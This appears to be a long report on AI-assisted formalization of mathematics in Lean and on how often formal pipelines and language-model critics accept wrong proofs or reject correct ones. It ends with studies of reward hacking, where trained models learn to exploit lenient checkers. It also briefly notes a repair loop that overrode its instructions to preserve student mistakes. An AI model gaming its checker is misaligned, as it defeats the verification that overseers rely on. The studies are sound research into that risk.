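Forecasts for formalizing the classification of finite simple groups went out of date just as quickly. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes FormaTheoria, a system that formalized four of the classification's key theorems between January and August 2026. Zhou Yuan, one of its developers, said that a complete formalization was still very far off. The article appeared on 3 September, and Axiom released a complete formalization on 26 October. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). At one working week per page, one person would have needed about 300 years to formalize it.

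Individual mathematicians can now formalize their own papers. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, reports that formalizing a 145-page paper he had written with a colleague took about 36 hours and produced 270,000 lines. In April he did not expect to be doing this by the end of the year. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, writes that about ten hours of Lean classes were enough for him to check with confidence that his papers were formalized correctly.

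### How people checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper. Experts had no written argument to read, so their confidence depended on the formal check.

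The statement was the easy part. Mathlib already contained it, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully. Slightly rearranged, it looks like this:

```lean
theorem riemann (s : ℂ) (hz : riemannZeta s = 0) (hs : s ≠ 1)
    (ht : ¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) : s.re = 1 / 2 := by sorry
```

The theorem is that every complex number `s` at which the zeta function is zero has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The condition `s ≠ 1` excludes the one point where the function has no value in ordinary mathematics.

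A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. The community wrote the statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools, comparator and a comparison mode in con-leche, then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the one in that file. Several kernels accepted the exported proof, including the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and others by outside developers. The kernels worked on a plain data file, so malicious code in the Lean source could not interfere.

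*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) describes one set of these checks. All 175,187 modules of the proof compiled, and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict because they didn't support one kind of inductive type in the proof. A newer version of con-leche supported it and accepted the proof.

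### Concepts that Mathlib lacks

A reader could check the statement of the Riemann hypothesis quickly because Mathlib already defines the zeta function. The Hodge conjecture is much harder to state in Lean. It is roughly the claim that certain features of a shape described by polynomial equations come from smaller shapes of the same kind. Stating it requires the cycle class map, which links the smaller shapes to those features, but Mathlib doesn't have it. Xena reports that a draft of the formal statement, with no proof, relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

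The classification of finite simple groups also rests on about 5,600 lines of largely unchecked definitions, but the existence of a proof is evidence that those definitions are right. Nobody has proved the Hodge conjecture, so its formal statement lacks that evidence. A mistake in those 10,000 lines could make the formal statement too easy to prove, and an AI system might then prove it without proving the actual conjecture.

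Axiom's definitions could be checked against a second set. In *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, Höhn (2026) constructs 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and proves in Lean that each is simple and how many elements it has. If somebody proved that Axiom's definitions describe the same groups, an error in its definitions of those 15 would be much less likely, but the other 11 would still need checking.

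A proof is also hard to formalize when it uses theory that the proof library lacks. In May 2026 OpenAI disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The argument is short, but it uses class field theory, a large part of number theory that Mathlib didn't contain. *Formalize everything, now!* (Asher, 2026) reports that one formalization took about 33,000 lines by assuming two results from that theory, while a complete one took 1.2 million.

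Some fields may suit Lean less well than others. Quanta Magazine's *In Math, Rigor Is Vital* (2026) reported in March that Lean and its library were a good fit for number theory and algebraic geometry, but not for graph theory or category theory. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) tested AI models on 341 tasks from 24 advanced sources. In each task, an AI agent receives a proof in ordinary language and a formal statement that experts have checked, and has to build any missing definitions and intermediate results. How well the models could do that explained their success better than the area of mathematics did.

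These gaps are temporary, but finished projects don't automatically fill them. Claude proved several deep theorems only in the special cases needed for Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic acknowledges that the code isn't yet in a form Mathlib would accept. Asher concludes that the next project can't simply reuse it. Mathlib also relies on human reviewers, who work more slowly than the agents.

### The size of the code

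Building the Fermat proof takes about five and a half hours on a machine with 96 processor cores and more than 150 gigabytes of memory. Asher reports that comparator then needs another 15 hours and up to 300 gigabytes. Few mathematicians have access to such a machine, so most have to rely on somebody else's check.

The Riemann proof is longer, but checking it showed that this problem is shrinking quickly. The exported file was about 61 gigabytes. Nanoda checked it in 28 minutes on 80 threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64 threads, using about 50 gigabytes of memory. De Moura had warned in October that checking with external kernels didn't scale to projects of this size, but it now seems to, at least for someone with a large server. The official kernel was slower because it used only one thread, and it was still running when Sutherland last updated his page that evening.

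Formalizing all of mathematics would be a far larger project than any of these. Asher cites an estimate of about 10 billion lines of Lean from Jared Duker Lichtman, who has called for a coordinated effort to do it. That is about 770 times the length of the Fermat proof, and at the same number of tokens per line it would take about 4.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is very rough, and a well-organized library would avoid much of the repetition in separate projects.

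A library also has to be maintained, which is harder to automate than writing a single proof. If someone changes a definition, proofs that used the old version may stop working. New releases of Lean cause similar trouble. For example, the copy of lean4lean that came with Lean 4.36 couldn't read the Riemann proof, which used Lean 4.33.

### What papers leave out

A mathematician who has proved a claim for *a* ≤ *b* may write that the case *b* ≤ *a* follows "by symmetry". Lean requires a proof of both cases. This theorem is that the larger and the smaller of two numbers add up to the same total as the numbers themselves:

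```lean
theorem larger_plus_smaller (a b : ℝ) : max a b + min a b = a + b := by
  rcases le_total a b with h | h
  · rw [max_eq_right h, min_eq_left h, add_comm]
  · rw [max_eq_left h, min_eq_right h]
```

The `rcases` line splits the proof into the two cases, and each line with a dot proves one of them. Mathlib has a tactic that avoids the repetition, but the writer still has to prove that the cases are interchangeable. That is easy here, but in a long argument an earlier assumption may treat *a* and *b* differently, and then the cases are not interchangeable.

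Diagrams can hide long proofs. A picture makes it obvious that a closed curve that doesn't cross itself has an inside and an outside, but proving this result, the Jordan curve theorem, takes many pages. Papers also appeal to folklore, results that specialists know but nobody has published. Someone formalizing the paper then has no written proof to follow and must find one, assume the result as an axiom, or stop.

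The literature on finite simple groups was a severe test, because about 100 mathematicians wrote it over several decades. 韩 reports that the papers use conflicting definitions, omit conditions stated earlier, and contain misprints that a human reader would correct without noticing. Filling one gap in the original proof took more than 20 years and a two-volume work of 1,220 pages. When FormaTheoria reaches a doubtful passage, it stops and prompts a person for input.

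Axiom's agents worked through all of this literature, so its style is no longer an absolute barrier to formalization. However, Axiom lists 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where a published argument had a problem and the formal proof used a different argument.

### Where mathematics meets the world

Some reasoning is only partly mathematical. In 1999 a British court convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons. An expert witness had testified that the chance of two natural cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. He had taken an estimate of 1 in 8,543 for one such death and squared it. In Lean, the calculation looks like this, where `r` is the probability of both deaths:

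```lean
theorem chance_of_both (p q r : ℚ) (hp : p = 1 / 8543) (hq : q = 1 / 8543)
    (independent : r = p * q) : r = 1 / 72982849 := by
  norm_num [independent, hp, hq]
```

The theorem is correct. But multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the first death doesn't make a second more likely, which may not hold for brothers, who share genes and a home. If a first death raised the chance of a second to 1 in 100, the answer would be about 1 in 850,000. Lean would also accept that theorem. Choosing between the two requires medical data, and Lean can't check whether the data describe real families.

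Even a correct value of `r` isn't the probability that the defendant is innocent. Double murders are very rare too, so a court has to compare how likely the two explanations are. Lean could check that comparison only after somebody supplied the probabilities. An appeal court quashed the conviction in 2003.

Formalization does help in one way, because the theorem has to list the assumption, here under the name `independent`, where a reader can question it. But a critic can question the assumption without a formal version.

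Word problems involve similar judgments, though usually easier ones. Suppose 1,128 soldiers need to travel in buses that hold 36 each. Lean will confirm that `1128 / 36 = 31`, because division of natural numbers drops the remainder, but 31 buses would leave 12 soldiers behind, so the right answer is 32. Whoever translates the question has to know that the number of buses must be whole and that every soldier must travel. Once the formal statement includes these conditions, the rest is ordinary mathematics.

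Some approximations in physics can become theorems, but others depend on measurement. A standard derivation for a swinging pendulum replaces sin *θ* with the angle *θ*. Lean can verify that the error is at most |*θ*|³/6, which is less than 0.0002 for an angle of 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. Lean can't verify that air resistance is small enough to ignore, because that depends on measurements of the actual pendulum.

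Heuristic estimates are hard to formalize fully, even in pure mathematics. Near a large number *n*, about one number in ln *n* (the natural logarithm of *n*) is prime. If we treat primes as independent random events, *n* and *n* + 1 are both prime with probability about 1/(ln *n*)², which wrongly predicts infinitely many such pairs. The only pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Mathematicians correct for such patterns and often get very accurate predictions. They can formalize a prediction as a conjecture, and they can prove theorems about a random model of the primes, but neither proves that the actual primes behave like the model. A later proof may settle a particular prediction, so this limit is less permanent than the one on claims about the world.

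### Is it worth formalizing everything?

Asher wants to formalize all known mathematics as soon as possible. He argues that AI systems will soon produce more mathematics than people can read, and that each new result needs the theory it depends on to be formalized. If every project formalizes that theory separately, people pay for the same work repeatedly. A single public library would be expensive, but people would only have to pay for the work once.

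Seven Lean experts, including Avigad and Buzzard, support formalizing all of mathematics but think that doing it badly would be worse than not doing it (*How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, 2026). Their main objection is that a formal proof nobody uses has little value. When the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize a result on sphere packing, the mathematicians already working on it tried to clean up the code but found it easier to start again, still with a lot of help from AI. The group also expects the Fermat code to have little lasting value, since nobody seriously doubted the theorem. Buzzard was more positive when Anthropic announced the proof, and told the company that such code had become robust enough to build on.

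Their argument is strongest for theorems that mathematicians already trust. For a new AI-generated result, even ugly code can be worth having. The group accepts that Lean played a key role in establishing OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, whose written proof they call mostly incomprehensible. The case for having code is even stronger for the Riemann proof, because it had no written version.

Filippo Nuccio, who helps to maintain Mathlib, argues in *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that formalizing mathematics produces understanding as well as certainty. Taylor agrees that careful formalization led by a person gives perhaps the deepest understanding of a theorem. But he also uses quick AI formalization to confirm that one part of a long paper is right before he takes risks with the next, which can be useful even if he deletes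 the code afterwards.

Some mathematicians question the aim of formalizing mathematics. Aravind Asok told Quanta Magazine that the literature contains many errors but is remarkably robust, and that mathematicians could also respond to the errors by writing fewer papers. He doesn't want one way of doing mathematics to dominate. Emily Riehl would prefer people to use several proof assistants, because a shared library has to settle on one definition even where there are several good ones. They said this in March, when a formal proof usually took months. Formalization has become faster since then, which weakens the complaint that it wastes mathematicians' time but makes it more likely that one system will dominate.

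The Annals Challenge avoids much of the work of formalization by leaving out the proofs. It aims to state in Lean the theorems published in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal (Alonso, 2026, *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right*). People would still have to check the definitions and statements, but AI systems could add the proofs later.

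## How often does each kind of checker accept wrong work or reject correct work?

Lean's kernel never receives the written text. A fair comparison between Lean and a critic therefore has to use error rates for the whole formal process, from the written proof to the final verdict, including the translation and the search for a formal proof.

Most false acceptances by a formal pipeline come from the translation, which can, for example, silently correct a wrong step. *Magenta* (2026) describes a system that solves problems and checks its solutions in Lean. It calls the system's guarantee "soft" because a language model decides whether the formal statement matches the question.

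A pipeline that translates proofs into Lean can fail to confirm a correct proof because the translation is faulty or the prover is too weak. If it reports every failure as an error in the proof, it will reject many correct proofs. Reporting failures as "undecided" instead lowers the false rejection rate but doesn't increase the number of correct proofs the pipeline accepts.

### Student proofs checked in Lean

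In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) tested a formal pipeline on student work. Students write linear algebra proofs in ordinary language, and the system translates each step into a small Lean theorem, tries to prove it, and reports the result in ordinary language. In 23 study sessions, students submitted 137 proofs, many of them revisions of earlier attempts. Experts on the course judged 56 fully correct and found at least one wrong step in 57. The other 24 contained only correct steps but were incomplete.

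LeanSide accepted very few of the faulty or incomplete proofs. It rejected 15 of the 56 correct proofs (27%), marking 11 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete.

The experts also judged 1,038 individual steps correct and 117 wrong. LeanSide translated 18 of the correct steps (2%) and 22 of the wrong ones (19%) unfaithfully. In 12 cases, the student had made a small mistake that can't be written in Lean. For example, a matrix with 2 rows and 3 columns can't be multiplied by itself, but it can be multiplied by its transpose. When a student forgot a transpose, Lean rejected the statement, and LeanSide's repair loop corrected it despite instructions to preserve the student's mistakes.

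Guo and colleagues measured accuracy only on steps that LeanSide had translated faithfully. Of the 95 wrong steps in this group, LeanSide accepted one, which it had misclassified as a restatement of a known fact and so never checked. But this measure excludes silent corrections, the most likely way for a wrong step to pass. If all 22 mistranslated steps had passed, the false acceptance rate for steps would have been 20% instead of 1%. LeanSide gave students some protection by showing them its interpretation of each step, and they recognized 83% of the unfaithful interpretations.

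LeanSide also rejected 40 (4%) of the 1,020 correct steps that it had translated faithfully. The proofs averaged between eight and nine steps, so if each step carried an independent 4% risk, LeanSide would wrongly reject at least one step in about 29% of fully correct proofs. It actually did so in 20% of them.

Many of these rejections came from the system's design. LeanSide uses fast, fairly weak models so that students don't have to wait, and it gives the models a library of small theorems prepared for each question. An unusual approach could need a theorem that the library lacked. Students also left out details that a human reader would infer, such as the sizes of new matrices. A slower and stronger prover would probably reject fewer correct proofs, but a new research problem would have no prepared library.

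### Does a failure in Lean mean that the proof is wrong?

In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write proofs, mostly of competition problems, in which every sentence came with its own Lean step. The models did not receive Lean's response. If Lean rejected a step, another model tried once to repair the syntax. Claude Opus 5 then judged 99 of the written proofs without access to Lean's labels.

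| Label based on Lean | Proofs | Opus 5 found an error | Opus 5 found no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 52 | 1 | 51 |
| Incorrect | 47 | 27 | 20 |

If Opus 5 was right about every proof, the Lean labels rejected 28% of the correct proofs in this sample and accepted 4% of the wrong ones. But Opus 5 is itself a critic and may have missed errors in some of the 20 proofs. The models also had only one attempt at each formal proof, so a pipeline that retries would fail less often.

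The apparent cause of a failed formal proof helps somewhat in telling whether the written step is sound. When a model attributed the failure to a formal problem, such as using an equation in the wrong direction, Opus 5 usually judged the step sound (28 of 30 in that example). When the model attributed it to an unjustified assumption in the mathematics, Opus 5 still judged 13 of 30 steps sound. A missing formal proof is therefore better treated as an abstention than as a rejection.

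### Answers that Lean can prove

Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, built this kind of abstention into CovCal, a system that chooses between final answers and doesn't judge written proofs. They used 378 problems from MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems. A small model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and the system grouped them by final answer. Another model translated the four most common answers into Lean statements, and a prover tried to prove them.

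CovCal uses three measures of how much Lean could check. Suppose 20 of the 32 solutions give the answer 1/2, 8 give 3/4 and 4 give 2. Lean can read the statements for 1/2 and 3/4, but the prover proves only the one for 1/2.

- **Typed coverage** is the share of solutions whose answer has a statement that Lean can read, here 28/32, or 87.5%.
- **Proved coverage** is the share whose answer has a formal proof, here 20/32, or 62.5%.
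- **Formal margin** is the share for the most common proved answer minus the share for the most common unproved one, here 62.5% − 25% = 37.5 percentage points.

If the prover had proved only the answer 2, proved coverage would have been 12.5% and the margin −50 points. Most solutions would then disagree with the proved answer, which suggests that the translation is wrong. The results fit this expectation:

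| Proved coverage | Problems | Problems with a proved answer | Proved answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 283 | 10 | 20% |
| 25% to 50% | 6 | 6 | 33% |
| 50% to 75% | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 75% or more | 85 | 85 | 96% |

The 20% at low coverage is only two problems out of ten. The 96% at high coverage is not all due to Lean, because coverage can be high only when most of the solutions agree, and agreement is itself a sign that the answer is right. Choosing the most common answer was right 91% of the time. Answering only when enough solutions agreed was right 97% of the time and covered 89% of the problems.

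Many of the formal proofs also had little to do with the problem. One annotator read 45 examples, and the researchers estimated from these that only about 43% of the proved statements were faithful. For a problem whose answer was 129, the translation was the first of these two statements:

```lean
theorem answer_129 : ∃ n : ℕ, n > 125 ∧ n = 129 := ⟨129, by norm_num, rfl⟩
theorem answer_130 : ∃ n : ℕ, n > 125 ∧ n = 130 := ⟨130, by norm_num, rfl⟩
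```

The first statement is only that some number above 125 equals 129. The second statement, for the wrong answer 130, is just as easy to prove. So a right answer can come with a proof that provides no evidence for it.

CovCal accepts a proved answer only if all three measures reach chosen thresholds and Lean hasn't proved two conflicting answers. To set the thresholds, it uses problems with known answers and looks for a rule whose error rate is at most 15%, with 95% confidence. If it finds none, it abstains on every problem.

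Certifying a rule requires a fair number of accepted answers. If a rule has a true error rate of 15%, the chance that it makes no mistakes in 19 accepted answers is 0.85¹⁹, or just under 5%, so 19 correct answers in a row are enough to certify one rule. But CovCal tries 125 combinations of thresholds, and one of them might do well by luck. Its stricter method corrects for this and needs at least 49 accepted answers without a mistake. CovCal had 151 problems for setting the thresholds, and the original translator led to a proof for only 28% of problems, or about 42 of the 151. With so few proofs, the stricter method failed in all 20 random divisions of the data. A less demanding method, which chooses the thresholds on one group of problems and tests them on another, succeeded in 12 of the 20.

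Replacing the translator with Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a model trained for formal proofs, raised the share of problems with a proof from 28% to 79%. The stricter method then succeeded in 17 of the 20 divisions, and CovCal accepted about 48% of the test problems with 98% accuracy. A version of Goedel four times as large produced proofs for only 64% of problems. The 43% estimate of faithfulness comes from the original translator, so we don't know whether faithfulness also improved.

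Mistranslations still occur with a newer translator. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to translate competition problems and a small model to prove them. In one setting, the system detected a mistranslation in 9.6% of the MATH-500 statements for which Lean had accepted a proof. For the 2025 AIME, a much harder competition, the figure was 87.5%, but this covers only a handful of cases because the prover proved only about 9% of the AIME statements. A plausible reason for the difference is that a faithful translation of a hard problem is usually too difficult for a weak prover, while a mistranslation may be easy, so the few statements it proves are mostly mistranslations.

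Many pipelines use a critic to catch mistranslations. *ProofPatch* (2026) tested one on 1,487 formal statements. It accepted about 13% of the unfaithful statements and rejected about 20% (calculated from the published figures) of the faithful ones. On graduate-level mathematics, only 40 of its 78 rejections were correct.

### Critics on proofs that experts have marked

*AdvancedMathBench* reports both error rates for critics that judge written proofs. Experts graded 888 proofs that models wrote for undergraduate and doctoral-level problems.

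| Critic | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (very high reasoning setting) | 27% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 4% |

Opus 4.8 rarely rejected a correct proof but accepted more than three in five wrong ones. GPT-5.5 caught many more errors but rejected about a fifth of the correct proofs. All four models would probably make fewer mistakes on typical proofs, because the benchmark's developers selected proofs on which a smaller model had given inconsistent verdicts.

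Some of the correct verdicts were based on wrong reasons. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the wrong proofs, but its reasons matched the experts' analysis for only 55%. An author who used its reports to repair a proof would sometimes work on the wrong step.

The developers also trained their own critic and tested it on 94 of the proofs that they had kept out of its training. With one reading, it accepted 23% of wrong proofs and rejected 19% of correct ones. When all eight of its readings had to accept a proof, these rates became 15% and 21%. The stricter rule rejected few additional correct proofs, so the critic must have wrongly objected to mostly the same proofs each time. On the same 94 proofs, GPT-5.5 accepted 20% of the wrong ones and rejected 37% of the correct ones. Using the same proofs makes the comparison fair, though the sample is small.

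Error rates can be much lower on other proofs. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tested three cheap models on ProofBench, a set of 435 competition proofs. Experts had passed only 94 of them. We can work out the error rates from the published precision and recall:

| Rule for accepting a proof | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | Accepted proofs that were wrong |
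|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the three models accept | 6% | 18% | 21% |
| All three models accept | 2% | 41% | 11% |

This doesn't mean that three cheap models are better than GPT-5.5, because the proofs in ProofBench came from older models, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the proofs in *AdvancedMathBench* were chosen for being hard to judge. Overall agreement with the experts would be a poor measure here, since a program that rejected every proof would agree with them 78% of the time.

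We can sometimes calculate a checker's minimum false acceptance rate from just its pass rate and the experts' pass rate on the same proofs. *QEDBENCH* reports that Llama 4 Maverick, a 2025 model, passed 90.2% of a set of university proofs, while experts passed 67.7%. Even if Llama passed every proof that the experts passed, the remaining 22.5% of the set that it passed must have been proofs they failed. The experts failed 32.3% of the set, so Llama's false acceptance rate was at least about 70%.

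### Newer models and doubtful labels

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested several newer models, but they report the two error rates combined as balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct proofs a critic accepts and the share of wrong proofs it rejects.

| Critic | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5% | 83.2% |
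| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0% | 81.8% |

Hard2Verify and ProcessBench both contain olympiad-level problems. Fable 5.1 scored 86% on Hard2Verify, which means its two error rates add up to 28 percentage points. It might accept 14% of wrong proofs and reject 14% of correct ones, or accept 24% and reject 4%. A critic with either pair of error rates would score 86%, but the two would be useful for different purposes. On ProcessBench, where a critic has to find the first wrong step in a shorter solution, the four models scored between 79.8 and 84.9 on a different combined measure.

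The labels on the proofs can also be wrong or depend on a convention. Hard2Verify counts every step that relies on an earlier mistake as incorrect. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects whether the solution is valid. A critic that flags every unjustified step can therefore do well on one benchmark and badly on another.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also made a benchmark of 200 proofs with labels based on Lean. All four models mislabelled the same 26 proofs, but the benchmark's own labels may be wrong for some of these. One of the 26 proofs concerns 1,985 different numbers whose prime factors are all less than 26. It sorts the numbers into 512 classes so that the product of any two in the same class is a perfect square. Step 5 removes pairs from the same class, one pair at a time, until at most 512 numbers are left. The written argument appears sound,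 because any collection of more than 512 numbers must have two in the same class. But the Lean version of the step failed, so the benchmark labels step 5 as the first error.

The written proof seems to have a gap at step 6, which counts the pairs by the square roots of their products. Two pairs can have the same root, since 1 × 36 and 4 × 9 both equal 6². Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first objected at step 6, and the benchmark counted both as wrong. Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 accepted every step, so they seem to have missed the gap.

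Human graders also disagree. Ospanov and colleagues had two people independently grade 48 olympiad solutions, each out of seven points. They gave the same grade to 58% of the solutions and came within one point of each other on 85%. When a critic is measured against expert grades, part of its error rate therefore reflects disagreement among the experts.

### Proofs from research

The evidence on research proofs comes from smaller samples. *SnapJudge* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol assess proofs from papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Reviewers had found a flaw in 17 of the proofs and described 13 others as correct. GPT-5.6 Sol rated 12 of the 17 and 2 of the 13 as seriously flawed. If the reviewers were right, it missed 29% of the flawed proofs and rejected 15% of the correct ones.

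*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) compared ordinary prompts for GPT-5.4 with an agent that checks each step and each cited theorem. With the ordinary prompts, GPT-5.4 repeatedly accepted invalid proofs and raised pedantic objections to valid ones. The agent accepted 8 of 11 valid proofs. It rejected one of the other three because the proof inverted the diagonal entries of a matrix, which the problem as stated allowed to be zero. The expert had assumed they were positive, as they usually are in that field. Whether this was a false rejection depends on whether the proof had to state that assumption.

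Nie and colleagues compared how well the same critic judges competition proofs and research proofs. They set its threshold so that it rejected at most 5% of correct proofs, then counted the wrong proofs it accepted. With GPT-5-mini, their system OSVerify accepted 17% of wrong proofs from the Putnam, a university competition, and 40% of wrong research-level proofs. When GPT-5-mini simply voted on each research proof, it accepted 57% of the wrong ones. They deliberately used weak models to imitate problems that are too hard for the critic. They also set the thresholds using proofs whose correctness they already knew, so a user with new proofs might get worse results.

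They give a formula for the work that remains for human experts. Let *p* be the share of proofs that are correct, *a* the critic's false acceptance rate and *r* its false rejection rate. For each correct proof that the critic accepts, an expert has to read, on average,

1 + (1 − *p*)*a* / (*p*(1 − *r*))

proofs in total. Suppose one research proof in ten is correct, and the critic accepts 40% of wrong proofs and rejects 5% of correct ones. The expert then reads about 4.8 proofs for each correct one. Without a critic, the expert would read ten.

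### An invented example

The following numbers are invented to show how the two kinds of checker can differ. Suppose 300 of 1,000 written proofs are wrong. A critic accepts 10% of the wrong proofs and rejects 5% of the correct ones. A formal pipeline accepts 1% of the wrong proofs and 40% of the correct ones, and returns "undecided" for the rest.

| | Critic | Formal pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proofs accepted | 30 | 3 |
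| Correct proofs accepted | 665 | 280 |
| Errors among accepted proofs | 4.3% | 1.1% |
| Correct proofs rejected | 35 | 0 |
| Correct proofs left undecided | 0 | 420 |

The proofs that the formal pipeline accepts are more likely to be correct, but it leaves 420 correct proofs and 297 wrong ones undecided.

Which checker is better depends on how harmful a mistake would be. The critic accepts 385 more correct proofs than the pipeline and 27 more wrong ones, or about 14 additional correct proofs for each additional wrong one. A mathematician looking for promising ideas may find that tradeoff acceptable, while a company that wants to rely on every accepted proof may not.

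If 700 of the 1,000 proofs were wrong instead of 300, 20% of the proofs the critic accepted would be wrong, compared with 5.5% of those the pipeline accepted.

The pipeline's advantage depends on its translations preserving the mistakes in the proofs. In the original example, if the translator silently corrected enough mistakes for the pipeline to accept 10% of the wrong proofs, the pipeline would accept 30 wrong proofs and 280 correct ones. Almost 10% of its accepted proofs would then be wrong, more than twice the critic's share. The pipeline does better than the critic on this measure only if it accepts fewer than about 4% of the wrong proofs.

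### Which comparisons are fair?

Comparing two checkers is fair if they judge the same proofs with the same information and answer the same question. Many published figures don't meet these conditions.

Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues (2026) report in *TCS-BENCH* that a critic was more than 90% accurate on 50 correct and 50 incorrect proofs in theoretical computer science. But the critic could consult a correct proof of each theorem, which wouldn't exist for a new result. The accuracy figure also doesn't separate false acceptances from false rejections. The critic could have made up to nine mistakes, and if all were false acceptances, it accepted 18% of the incorrect proofs.

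Results on final answers aren't comparable with results on proofs. *Theoria* (2026) describes a checker that works in ordinary language and can decline to give a verdict. It certified solutions to 105 of 185 expert-level questions (57%), and 9 of the 105 certified answers (8.6%) didn't match the answer key. The share of certified solutions with valid arguments may be lower than the share with correct answers. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), two AI auditors examined 57 certified solutions to science questions. The answer was right in 49 of them, but one auditor accepted 39 of the solutions and the other 36. They disagreed about 11, so neither count of valid arguments is definitive.

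The share of accepted proofs that are wrong is also easily confused with the share of wrong proofs that a checker accepts. For *LemmaBench* (2026), mathematicians reviewed 44 research-level proofs that a critic had accepted and confirmed between 67% and 83% of them, depending on which model wrote the proofs. Up to a third of the accepted proofs were therefore wrong, but the critic had accepted only about a tenth of all the proofs. If a quarter of the accepted proofs were wrong and the critic had rejected few correct ones, it accepted only about 3% of the wrong proofs. An and colleagues' experts agreed with all 17 of their critic's acceptances, but we can't tell from this how many correct proofs the critic rejected.

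None of these studies compared both a complete formal pipeline and a critic with experts' marks on the same proofs. Guo and colleagues had expert marks but no separate critic, while Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues compared Lean with Opus 5 but had no expert marks. LeanSide rejected 27% of correct student proofs and GPT-5.5 rejected 21% of correct proofs in *AdvancedMathBench*, but the student proofs were about linear algebra and the *AdvancedMathBench* proofs had been selected for difficulty. We can't tell from these figures which would reject more correct proofs from the same set.

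## Which checker holds up when an AI is trained to satisfy it?

A checker's error rate is measured on one set of test proofs, most of them from people or models with no practice at passing that checker. In reinforcement learning, a model rewarded whenever its proof passes will write more proofs like the ones that passed, including the wrong ones, so an error that was rare in the test can become common.

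### How rare errors become common

Suppose a critic accepts every correct proof and 1% of wrong ones, and a model finds a correct proof of a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts. In 10,000 attempts, the critic accepts about 10 correct proofs and 100 wrong ones, so about ten in eleven rewards go to wrong proofs before training has had any effect. Suppose also that the accepted wrong proofs share a style that the critic always accepts. Even if the critic doesn't change, its false acceptance rate climbs from 1% towards 100% as the model learns to write in that style.

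*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses training against a checker that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. If a share *p* of the model's responses pass, and a share *q* of those are wrong, a share *p*(1 − *q*) of all responses are correct. Training on the checker's verdicts raises *p* but doesn't control *q*. If *p* rose from 50% to 90% while *q* rose from 10% to 60%, the reward would nearly double, but the share of correct responses would fall from 45% to 36%.

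Wrong responses that the checker accepts influence training in proportion to how common they already are, so an increase in them can lead to further increases. In a simulation where 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start, training raised both the reward and the share of correct responses. With 30%, the share of correct responses rose and then fell, and with 50% it fell throughout.

The researchers also trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right about those two and wrong about the rest. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the responses to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Real critics are much less crude, so the example shows the mechanism but not the likely size of the effect.

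A program that reads only the prompts, responses and verdicts can't tell whether the checker has accepted wrong responses, because this record would look the same if every accepted response were correct. Detecting such errors requires outside information, such as audits. When a training method used audits that showed whether a random quarter of the accepted responses were correct, 95.2% of responses to new prompts were correct. These audits never made a mistake, but auditing a research proof requires an expert, who might make one.

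The kind of error a checker makes also matters. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a model to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. A program could compute exactly which facts had determined each decision. One lenient checker rewarded explanations for including enough facts but didn't penalize irrelevant ones, so the model learned to pad its explanations. The checker's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. With an exact checker, the true score rose to 0.871. A language-model judge that mostly ranked explanations in the right order did no harm. Leniency lowered the true score in every repetition, though by varying amounts. This suggests that scattered mistakes by a proof critic are less dangerous than consistent leniency towards something the prover can learn to produce.

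### Training against a critic

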